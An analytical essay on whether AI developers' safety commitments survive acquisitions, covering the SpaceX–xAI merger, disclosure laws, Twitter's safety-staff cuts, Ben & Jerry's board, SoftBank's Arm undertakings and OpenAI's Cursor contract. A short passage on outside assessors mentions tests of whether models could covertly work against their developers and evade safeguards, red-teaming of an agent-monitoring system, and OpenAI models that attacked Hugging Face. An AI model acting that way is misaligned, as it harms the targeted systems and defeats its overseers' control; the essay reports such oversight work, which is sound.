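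TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal* describes a long-term plan to launch a million tons of satellites a year, each ton supplying 100 kilowatts, to add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. That is about 450 times the mass SpaceX launched in 2025, and would take nearly 14 Starship flights a day at 200 tons each. If everything SpaceX launched in 2025 had been AI satellites of the planned design, they would have supplied about 155 megawatts, less than the roughly 200 megawatts its data centres on the ground added in the first three months of 2026. Musk could still be right about cost, because computing in orbit could be the cheapest kind even at a much smaller scale.

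On its first orbital test flight, in September, Starship released several satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, but the flight ended hours early after an engine problem, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). By October, the rocket had not yet entered commercial service. The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump* says data centres in space and a rapidly reusable Starship are both likely to take years.

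The forecast's deadline is more than a year away, so it hasn't failed. Testing it will mean comparing the full cost of an hour's computing in orbit, including launches and replacement satellites, with the price on the ground in 2028 or 2029. That ground price will probably be lower than today's.

Musk has a large personal stake in the project. About 302 million of his restricted shares vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and completes data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, a thousand times the figure in the long-term plan. This gives him a reason to keep trying but doesn't entitle anyone else to the cheap computing.

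### Where SpaceX's AI revenue comes from

SpaceX's AI business has grown quickly without any computers in orbit. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $7.56 billion, more than nine times as much as a year earlier, and it made an operating profit of $431 million, compared with a $1.7 billion loss in the same quarter of 2025. Khaleej Times reported that most of its AI revenue came from renting data centres to other developers, including Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, rather than from xAI's own models.

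It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the merger. xAI's data centres could already draw about 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and an independent xAI could have rented them out too. But SpaceX invested $7.7 billion in its AI business in the first quarter of 2026, more than nine times what that business earned in the same period. xAI had billions of dollars of debt and might have struggled to raise as much alone, although it and X together invested $12.7 billion in 2025. The main benefit of the deal may turn out to be SpaceX's money, which is different from the benefit Musk described in February but would fit the view that a large owner can protect a developer.

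Before the merger, xAI's parent company brought in little revenue compared with SpaceX, and much of it came from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Any payments from SpaceX to xAI now cancel out in the group's accounts. Payments from Tesla would still count as revenue because SpaceX doesn't own Tesla, even though Musk runs both. If SpaceX and Tesla merged, as investors have been discussing, those payments would cancel out too.

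The growth figures are also hard to interpret. SpaceX recalculated its past results as though it had always owned xAI and X, because Musk controlled all three. This makes 2025 and 2026 easier to compare, but the $3.2 billion of AI revenue for 2025 includes X, so it is a poor guide to how much customers were paying for Grok. The latest quarter also includes Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August. To judge demand for xAI's models, an investor would have to subtract revenue from X, Cursor, the data-centre rentals and any sales to Musk's other companies.

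### Companies bought for cheaper computing

Some buyers want a developer mainly because it has found a way to train or run models more cheaply. The developer's existing customers then depend on the buyer to keep offering them the technology.

Databricks, which sells data software to businesses, bought MosaicML in 2023 for tools that lowered the cost of training a model. Databricks kept selling training services, and in March 2024 it released DBRX, a model that the former MosaicML team helped build, and let others download its weights. The technology did reach people outside the company. But MosaicML had been selling its tools and releasing models before the sale, so outsiders might have gained as much if it had stayed independent.

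Nvidia's deal with Groq is harder to judge. Groq designs chips that run trained models quickly, which made it a small competitor to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, along with other staff. Groq said it would stay independent and keep its cloud service running, so its customers did not immediately lose anything. But some of the people best able to design its next chips now work for Nvidia. Nvidia could bring Groq's ideas to far more customers than Groq had, but it has less reason to sell them cheaply now that a competitor has lost its founder.

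Amazon's recent deal with Decart has a similar form. Decart is an Israeli start-up whose software gets more work out of existing AI chips. ABC Money's *Amazon Decart Deal* reports that Amazon is buying the software and hiring the founders and research team, apparently without taking over the whole company. The reported price of $7.5 billion comes from unnamed sources, and ABC Money found no filing by Amazon that mentions the deal. If that price is accurate, Amazon is paying more than twice the $3.1 billion at which investors had reportedly valued Decart.

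Software like this saves money by spreading the cost of a chip over more answers. If it raises a chip's output by 25%, the chip cost of each answer falls by 20%. Amazon's cloud business can use the saving to cut its prices or keep the money. It could also stop other companies from using the software, which would leave anyone running models on a rival's cloud worse off than before the deal.

It is too early to know which Amazon will choose. AI computing has been getting cheaper everywhere, so a fall in Amazon's prices would not be enough to tell. Better evidence would be Amazon's prices falling more than Microsoft's and Google's, on similar chips, after Amazon starts using the software.

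## What published information could show

Cloud companies publish their prices, so anyone will be able to check whether Amazon's fall faster than its rivals'. Developers publish much less about their safety work, and a new owner can decide to publish even less. To test whether a promise has survived a sale, an outsider would want at least this information:

| Information | Main weakness | What the law yields now |
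|---|---|---|
| Number of safety staff, by type of work | A new owner can relabel jobs, and a total hides who left | Usually only a total for the whole company |
| Safety's share of computing power | Some work helps safety and capability equally, and some needs little computing | No general duty to publish it |
| Tests finished before each release, with results | A developer can choose tests that its model will pass | Summaries in California, and in New York from 2027 |
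| Who can stop a release, and when they last did | People may hold the power and never dare to use it | A description in the developer's safety framework |
| The same figures from before the sale | The old owner may never have collected them | Older documents, if somebody kept copies |

Figures from before the sale are the hardest to get, because the people who hold them work for the buyer once the deal closes. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory with 20 safety staff under its new owner used to have 10 or 50. The seller could easily publish these figures before the deal closes.

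No single figure is enough to show whether a promise survived an acquisition. Suppose a laboratory has 60 people testing models before and after a sale, but the new owner raises the number of releases from three a year to twelve. The number of testers per release falls from 20 to five, even though the headcount hasn't changed. Five may be plenty if most of the new releases are small updates, so an outsider would also want to know what the testers did.

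Staff numbers and spending are poor measures of safety, because automation can reduce both without weakening the tests. Assessors can test the checks directly by planting faults and counting how many the laboratory catches. If it catches 80% both before and after the sale, with a third fewer staff afterwards, the buyer has probably made the work more efficient. If the rate drops to 50%, the cuts probably weakened the checks. The planted faults have to be about equally hard to find each time, which is difficult to arrange while models keep improving.

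### What companies tell investors

American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. They must report how many people they employ, but no rule requires an AI developer to say how many of those employees work on safety.

In its June prospectus, SpaceX reported more than 22,000 full-time employees but did not break down the total. xAI had a safety team of about three people in 2025. A team of three would be 0.014% of SpaceX's employees, so the company could triple it or close it without visibly changing the total.

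SpaceX can give precise figures for a programme that interests investors, such as the $3,004 million it reported for 2025 research spending on its Starship rocket. It also warned that dealing with the risks of AI "may require substantial investment in testing, moderation, guardrails" and other measures, but it gave no figure for that investment.

The prospectus is more useful on legal trouble. SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carry heightened risks, and that Ireland's data protection regulator had opened a large inquiry into the use of personal data with Grok. It also said the US Federal Trade Commission was asking how companies had evaluated the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children. These inquiries may produce facts that SpaceX would not have volunteered.

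Company filings can omit even large staff changes. SOC Investment Group, an investor organisation, complained that SpaceX's IPO filing left out the exit of most of xAI's co-founders after the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The filing also didn't mention Musk's public statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

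AI safety groups had written a separate letter warning SpaceX's investors about xAI. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser whose new nonprofit helped write it, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the leading developers "nearly across the board". Hedley campaigns for stricter practices, so this isn't a neutral ranking. But the letter also argued that weak safety work could lead regulators to act against the whole company, which matters even to investors who care only about money.

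Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. The document contains nearly 100 pages of risk factors, and in it Anthropic gives no assurance that its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks will succeed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that the company might have to withdraw or retrain released models "at significant expense". Investors learn from these passages that safety may cost money, but not how much Anthropic intends to spend on it.

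thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the workforce at about 5,300 and thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. It had a reason to, because it was trying to sell shares. The 6% safety share of research computing that Anthropic reported separately is more useful.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports one promise in Anthropic's prospectus with a dollar figure, a $200 million commitment to work with governments on AI's economic effects. That work is not safety testing. In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX.

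A large buyer's accounts usually show even less. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models together with philanthropy and other shared costs, so its shareholders can't see what Google DeepMind spends or how much of that goes to safety.

### What a British bidder must publish

Britain's Takeover Code is stricter about claimed savings. A bidder that is paying with its own shares and gives a figure for the savings it expects must publish two reports, one from accountants on whether it compiled the figure properly on the basis it describes, and one from its financial advisers on whether it prepared the figure with due care. The bidder must also explain its assumptions, break down the total, give the starting figure for any comparison and identify any losses it expects the deal to cause.

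In the invented deal, $100 million of the $500 million in yearly savings came from cutting safety tests. A detailed enough breakdown would reveal that cut, but the accountants could still approve the savings figure because stopping the tests does save money.

The Code also requires a bidder to state its plans for the target's staff and research, and to report a year later on whether it carried them out. These statements are weaker than binding undertakings, but they give outsiders a dated plan to compare with what happened. But the Code mainly covers public companies based in Britain. DeepMind was private when Google bought it, so Google did not have to publish any of this.

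American rules are looser. A buyer may add expected synergies to the combined accounts it shows investors, but it doesn't have to.

### Transparency laws and a change of owner

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to companies that have trained a model, or started training one, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. That total includes the revenue of affiliates, such as an owner, so a sale can add to a developer's duties. For example, a developer with $50 million in annual revenue would take on the heaviest duties once a company like Google owned it.

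A company that is bought whole keeps its duties because it still exists as the same company. The duties of someone who buys only a model are less certain, since the law applies to whoever trained it. Most of the likely buyers train large models themselves and so already have duties under the law, but they would apply their own framework to the purchased model, not the seller's. After a licence-and-hire deal, the old company remains responsible for the models it trained, while the buyer's framework covers whatever its new staff build next.

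A buyer may rewrite the framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of making a material change. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework. Outsiders can't make the buyer keep the old version, but they can compare it with the new one and judge the explanation, which nobody outside Google could do with DeepMind's 2014 contract.

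With each new frontier model, large developers must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes the role of outside evaluators. These reports would show whether a new owner had stopped using outside evaluators. Risks from models that a company uses internally are harder to follow because the public doesn't see the summaries of those risk assessments, which the company sends to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

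New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to identify their owners in statements filed with a new state office, so at least the state should learn of a sale.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. An independent audit is much better evidence than a company's own account. However, if a new owner weakens the company's framework, the auditor will presumably check the company against the weaker version.

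The European Union's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A buyer that relaunches a model under its own brand would therefore normally become the provider.

Providers of the most powerful models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out what a developer following the code might promise. The developer would review its framework at least once a year, and also after any material change that could undermine the framework or the company's adherence to it. A sale that broke up the safety team would seem to require such a review. The developer would also allocate resources to safety and keep a log of changes to the framework, and people could use the log to trace what a new owner had changed.

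The EU's AI Office sees much more than the public, which gets only summaries of the framework and of the reports on each model, and only where necessary. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. If Meta bought a developer that had signed, the Act would still apply, but Meta could try to show compliance in another way.

### Safety staff at Twitter

None of these laws makes a developer publish the size of its safety team. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, obtained that figure for Twitter by demanding it.

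Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In June 2023, Australia's eSafety Commissioner used its powers under the Online Safety Act to ask the company how it was dealing with hate on the service. The regulator also asked for staff numbers at the time of the sale and at the end of May 2023. It published the answers in January 2024.

| Twitter staff worldwide | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
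| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators on the payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The 30% fall in the total badly understates the change because the contract moderators, by far the largest of these groups, shrank the least. The most serious loss was among the engineers who built the tools for finding abuse, whose number fell by four-fifths.

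The result also depends on whether one counts safety engineers or measures their share of the staff. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that he had cut the workforce from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, or by roughly 80%, so the safety engineers' share stayed about the same. But the service hadn't shrunk by 80%, so the number of engineers is a better guide here.

The sale of Twitter very probably caused most of the cuts. Musk began mass layoffs about a week after taking over. Other technology companies were also cutting jobs, but Meta, which had no new owner, announced cuts of about a quarter of its workforce over the same period. Twitter also became slower to respond to reports, taking 20% longer for hateful tweets and 75% longer for hateful direct messages.

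The objection that an owner can change the labels applies less to these figures, because eSafety chose the categories and requested the figures for both dates at once. However, eSafety still had to rely on the company's own count.

X Corp. even had to answer an earlier notice that eSafety had sent to its predecessor, Twitter Inc. The regulator sent that notice, about child sexual exploitation, in February 2023. Twitter Inc. merged into X Corp. the following month, and X Corp. argued that it didn't have to answer a notice addressed to a company that no longer existed. Australia's Federal Court rejected this argument in 2024, and X Corp. lost its appeal in 2025.

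This case did not involve tests of AI models, but a regulator with similar powers over AI developers could ask for the same kind of figures around the time of a sale.

### Assessors inside the laboratory

Some questions need a person who can look at a company's systems and talk to its staff. OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators are the largest attempt so far to arrange this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

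- Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It can use some unreleased models and records of past interventions.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
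- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some of its discoveries.

This work could show whether OpenAI's safeguards are effective, which staff numbers cannot. But the evaluators will study models and monitoring, not budgets or who can stop a release. If a buyer took over OpenAI and quietly removed the safety team's power to delay a launch, these assessments might not detect it.

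Earlier assessments were small. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

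Charnock and colleagues want assessors to work inside laboratories continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details, but the assessors would keep editorial control and say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Quarterly reports would be particularly useful around a sale, because the last one before the deal would give outsiders the earlier figures they usually lack. A new owner could still end the arrangement unless the contract prevented it.

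Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. An assessor working at a developer's offices may see unreleased research by accident, and a full account of how a model failed a weapons test could help someone repeat the failure. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off site. California's law lets companies black out trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why. These concerns justify protecting models and methods, but a competitor would gain little from learning that 40 people had tested a model, especially after a six-month delay.

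### Audits under the White House Accord

The White House Accord also calls for independent checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: the company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

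The White House set dates for these steps in December. Each company is to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies settle the standards for the audit.

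The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and has no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers involves publishing them, so an outsider may learn that an audit took place but not whether the company passed.

The committee may also be less independent at an acquired developer, because the relevant board is the buyer's, which for xAI is SpaceX's. Before its share sale, SpaceX warned investors that Musk would be able to choose most of its board members and that it intended to use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules. Its committee could still do honest work, but the members would owe their seats largely to Musk, whose company they were checking.

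### When the assessor is sold

Companies that evaluate AI models can be acquired too. Haize Labs, a start-up founded in 2024, attacked and safeguarded models for leading AI developers. Dina (2026) reports in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* that Beacon, a Canadian company that owns 45 software businesses, bought the start-up in September. The team became Beacon's research group, and the start-up's chief executive now leads work on an AI system for Beacon's companies.

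Haize Labs lost its independence, but Beacon isn't a frontier developer and has no obvious reason to hide faults in anyone's models. The greater loss is probably in testing capacity, because people who used to test leading models will now spend much of their time on software for campgrounds and builders.

The conflict is more direct when a developer buys the company that makes the tests. OpenAI has bought Promptfoo, whose tools help businesses find weaknesses in AI systems. The tools may work as well as before, but a customer choosing between OpenAI and a rival now has a reason to question the results.

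An evaluator might also be lenient with a developer that it hopes will buy it. A contract could require the evaluator to disclose any acquisition offer from the developer and bar its staff from joining the developer for a time. Charnock and colleagues suggest such cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets, and these periods would also help protect the evaluator's judgement.

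## What can hold a buyer to its promises

Staff figures and test reports can reveal a broken promise, but they change little unless somebody can stop the buyer or penalize it. A developer's staff and the public care most about its safety work but usually have the least power to do either. A director, a regulator, or a supplier whose product the buyer needs may have more.

### Terms of the merger agreement

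A seller can write safety promises into the merger agreement, the contract that sets the terms of the sale. If the buyer breaks one, a court can award damages or issue an injunction ordering the buyer to comply.

The agreement is hard to enforce because, as with DeepMind, the buyer ends up owning the other main party to it. The former shareholders lose no money if the buyer closes a safety team, so they would struggle to prove damages.

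Staff and users did not sign the agreement, but a court may still let them sue if the signatories meant to give them that right. Lawyers routinely add a clause ruling this out. Unilever's *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2000), for its purchase of the food company Bestfoods, has a section titled "No Third-Party Beneficiaries". Under such a clause, a safety researcher could have no right to sue if the buyer agreed to keep a team of 60 and then kept only six.

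The signatories can make exceptions, and Unilever made several when it bought the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's that same year. In the merger agreement, its subsidiary Conopco agreed that Ben & Jerry's would not start major job cuts for at least two years, would keep substantial operations in Vermont for at least five, and would maintain its "liveable wage" policy. Two named people, acting together, could sue over these promises, and Conopco had to pay their reasonable legal fees. Conopco also needed their written consent to change the terms.

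Two Ben & Jerry's directors could sue at Unilever's expense over jobs, wages, Vermont and a few other matters. This right did not cover the board's authority over the social mission, which later became the subject of the dispute, although Food Online (2000) reported that the directors could sue to protect that mission.

### A protected board at Ben & Jerry's

Unilever's offer valued Ben & Jerry's at $326 million, according to Just Food, and left the company with an independent board. Seven of the eleven directors were independent and chose their own successors. Conopco, a Unilever subsidiary, appointed one director and could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

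The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. Unilever controlled finance and operations, had the final say on the annual business plan, and chose the chief executive after consulting a committee of directors. A similar board at an AI developer could block a model's release but not set the safety budget.

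Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, thought the lack of an end date set this deal apart. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The foundation, which is the company's charity, and the independent directors filed the brief together. They say the board stopped a Vermont factory from closing, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ingredients. They also say Unilever paid the foundation more than $68 million over 24 years. This is one side's account, but even Unilever's critics say the arrangement mostly worked for two decades.

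Ben & Jerry's agreement with Unilever began to fail in 2021, when the ice cream maker's board decided to stop sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In 2022, Unilever sold the rights to the brand in Israel to a local business. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue, with both of Unilever's appointees voting against. A judge refused to block the sale while the case continued because the board had not shown irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December 2022, and Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority.

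In November 2024 the independent directors sued again, accusing Unilever of suppressing statements about Gaza and later about Donald Trump. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's. In December 2025 it spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which took over Ben & Jerry's. According to the brief, Magnum had told investors that the brand's governance would not change. Within days of the spin-off, Magnum introduced eligibility rules for directors, including a retroactive nine-year term limit. It removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and told two of her colleagues to leave by the end of the year. By September 2026, six of the eight board members had gone, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

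Magnum says it only updated the company's governance, in line with the merger agreement (Marrow, in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). The directors reply that disqualifying people is the same as removing them, and that nobody made the written request the agreement requires.

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He found that the directors could not sue for the company because the board's listed powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The court acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the agreement gives the board. The board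 had primary responsibility for the mission, but only a company that Magnum owns could go to court to defend it.

The directors can still challenge the eligibility rules. The merger agreement expressly lets any sitting director sue to enforce its limits on removal, and this part of the arrangement has lasted best. Claims over missed payments also continue. But litigation is slow, so even if the old directors win, other people will have run the board in the meantime. Wells-Spackman (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that, days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely.

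Magnum then filed its own claims against Mittal, accusing her of abusive conduct and of directing foundation money to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called this an attempt to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights. No court has decided who is right yet, but the risk of being sued personally may discourage people from joining such a board.

Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen told Fortune (2026) that fighting a much larger opponent in court is hard, and that critics need to win over the public instead. He and Jerry Greenfield have since explored moving the company into employee ownership. Magnum would have to agree, but says the brand is not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.

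The board lasted much longer than DeepMind's safety board, which met once. But its history fits the prediction that promises fail when keeping them becomes expensive. A stronger version of the board would let directors sue to enforce any of their powers, cover their legal fees, and prevent the owner from changing who may serve.

Another way to protect a board is to let a separate organisation appoint it. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the directors of its for-profit business, and can also remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares. A buyer of all the other shares would not get that power. But the nonprofit can choose to give up its special shares, so the protection depends on the people who run the nonprofit.

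### SoftBank's promises about Arm

Under British takeover law, a bidder for a listed company can give a post-offer undertaking, which is a promise that a public body, the Takeover Panel, can enforce. Giving one is voluntary, but a bidder that does so must comply (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016). The bidder must report to the Panel in writing, and the Panel can require an independent supervisor and ask a court to order compliance (Conventus Law, 2016).

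A bidder that only states its intentions must do so honestly and on reasonable grounds. If it departs from them within twelve months, it must consult the Panel and may have to make an announcement, according to Osborne Clarke's *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court*.

The Japanese investor SoftBank gave the first such undertakings in July 2016, when it offered £24 billion for the chip designer Arm. The British government had wanted the job promises made binding, and SoftBank appointed the accountants Grant Thornton to audit them (Meyer (2016)). It promised to do the following within five years of the takeover:

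- at least double Arm's staff in Britain, from 1,749 to 3,498;
- keep technical employees at 76.7% of the total, so that it could not reach the target by hiring cheaper staff;
- increase the number of employees outside Britain;
- keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge.

City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won "national interest" backing from Theresa May* gives the two figures for British staff. According to City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs*, the companies also published the headcount as of 5 September 2016, the day the takeover was due to close. That left little room to dispute the starting point later. The overseas promise was much weaker, because one extra employee would have satisfied it.

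After a year Arm had 2,173 employees in Britain (ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out*), an increase of 424, when an even pace would have required about 350. By the end of the five years it had roughly 3,500, so SoftBank appears to have met its main target. In March 2022, Arm announced plans to cut up to 15% of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States. The undertakings had expired six months earlier and no longer protected jobs, but the recent collapse of a planned sale to Nvidia may explain the cuts better than the expiry does.

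The Arm acquisition shows that outsiders can check a numerical promise. It is weaker evidence that the promise changed what SoftBank did, because SoftBank bought Arm to expand it and might have hired as many people without the promise.

HSF Kramer (2017), the law firm that advised the Panel on the undertakings, expected them to remain rare and described them as suited to "specific, objective commitments". A promise to develop AI responsibly would be too vague, but one to complete a named set of tests before each release might qualify if the developer is among the few that the Takeover Code covers.

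### Conditions and fines in merger review

Competition authorities have more leverage over a buyer than most other bodies because they can block the deal. In December 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority used this power to make Vodafone and Three's network investment plan a binding condition of their merger. The companies estimated the plan would cost £11 billion and had eight years to carry it out. They also agreed to cap some prices for three years to protect customers while they built the new network.

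Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, monitors the work with the CMA, so competition officials did not have to become experts in network engineering. If the company falls behind, the CMA can take it to court. Newer powers also let the CMA fine companies up to 5% of worldwide turnover for breaking merger undertakings. The merger closed in May 2025, so it is too early to know whether the company will make the full investment.

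An authority can also punish a company for misleading it during a review. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017.

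The fine was less than 1% of the $19 billion price Facebook had announced for WhatsApp, and the Commission left its approval of the merger in place. The approval had not relied on the false statement alone, since the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook did combine the data. The fine punished Facebook for giving wrong information, not for breaking a promise. If Facebook had truthfully said that it could match the accounts but did not intend to, it might have been able to change its mind later without paying anything.

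### What a consumer regulator can do

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to hold Facebook to WhatsApp's promises to users that it collected little data and would not use it for advertising. In April 2014, before the deal closed, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, Jessica Rich, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep honouring these promises whoever owned it. Breaking them could be a deceptive practice, which federal law forbids. She added that the companies needed users' clear consent to use previously collected data in ways that contradicted the promises.

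This is one of the few official statements that a privacy promise outlasts a sale. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that advertises its safety tests to customers. But when WhatsApp began sharing data with Facebook in 2016, it gave existing users 30 days to opt out of having the data used for advertising, rather than asking them to opt in. Privacy groups complained to the FTC, which announced no case over the change. Its $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019 concerned other conduct, though the privacy programme it required also covers WhatsApp.

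A formal order is stronger than a letter because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order. In May 2022, five months before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company agreed to pay $150 million and accept a new 20-year order. The FTC had accused it of targeting advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for account security. The order required a full privacy and security programme and regular independent assessments.

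Musk had not agreed to the order, but it bound the company after he bought it. Late in 2022 he told staff to give outside writers broad access to internal files. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, later told Congress that long-serving employees had limited the access to protect users' private data, and that following Musk's instruction could have violated the order. The company, by then called X, asked a federal court in July 2023 to end or change the order, arguing that FTC officials had put improper pressure on the outside assessor. The court refused that November.

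Twitter's case is good evidence that an FTC order can survive a hostile change of owner and give employees a reason to resist instructions. But the order was about privacy, and it did not prevent Twitter from losing four-fifths of its trust and safety engineers in the same period. The FTC could impose it only because Twitter had already misused people's data, so a developer with a clean record would have no such order for a buyer to inherit.

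### A supplier that can leave

After SpaceX bought the coding start-up Cursor, enforcement came from a supplier. Cursor let programmers choose among several companies' models, including OpenAI's. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after the deal closed, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and would not supply its upcoming models, including Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It alleged that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk took over, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

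OpenAI could do this because its contract had a change-of-control clause, which gave it a limited time to cancel if somebody bought Cursor. It did not have to wait for SpaceX to do something wrong and then prove it in court, so the clause is quicker than any of the other devices. The penalty, losing a product that customers use, also takes effect without a judge.

OpenAI's leverage was limited because it served only 5% of Cursor's customers, according to a post by Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). Hours after the announcement, Anthropic said it would increase the computing power behind its own models in Cursor (Euronext). A buyer that can replace a supplier that quickly has little reason to make concessions. Programmers who relied on OpenAI's models had less protection than either company. The Next Web's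 *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that European rules on switching cloud services help customers only when they leave a provider, not when the provider stops serving them.

OpenAI extended the access past the November deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, now called Grok Build, and adds its newest ones. The Standard (2026) reported that the deal includes "stronger protections" on how customers and SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, along with improvements to OpenAI's own safeguards. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

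OpenAI said it distrusted the new owner and had better terms three months later, so the threat appears to have worked, though nobody outside the companies knows what the protections are. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses at commercial reasons: OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its planned stock-market listing, and SpaceX may have hoped to rent it data centres. OpenAI also competes with SpaceX, and its chief executive has feuded with Musk for years.

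The episode is better evidence that a supplier can reopen a contract than that a supplier will protect the public. OpenAI was defending its own terms of service, and the NHS trusts in the DeepMind Health case also had their own interests. Users benefit if a supplier's terms happen to require safe use, but they may never find out if the supplier relaxes those terms for a good price.

### Should competition authorities weigh AI safety?

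Most of these mechanisms are narrow or slow, so some people want competition authorities to consider safety whenever they review the sale of an AI developer. An authority can block a deal before it closes, when the buyer is most willing to make concessions. It can also demand internal documents, so it may learn of plans to cut a safety team before other outsiders could.

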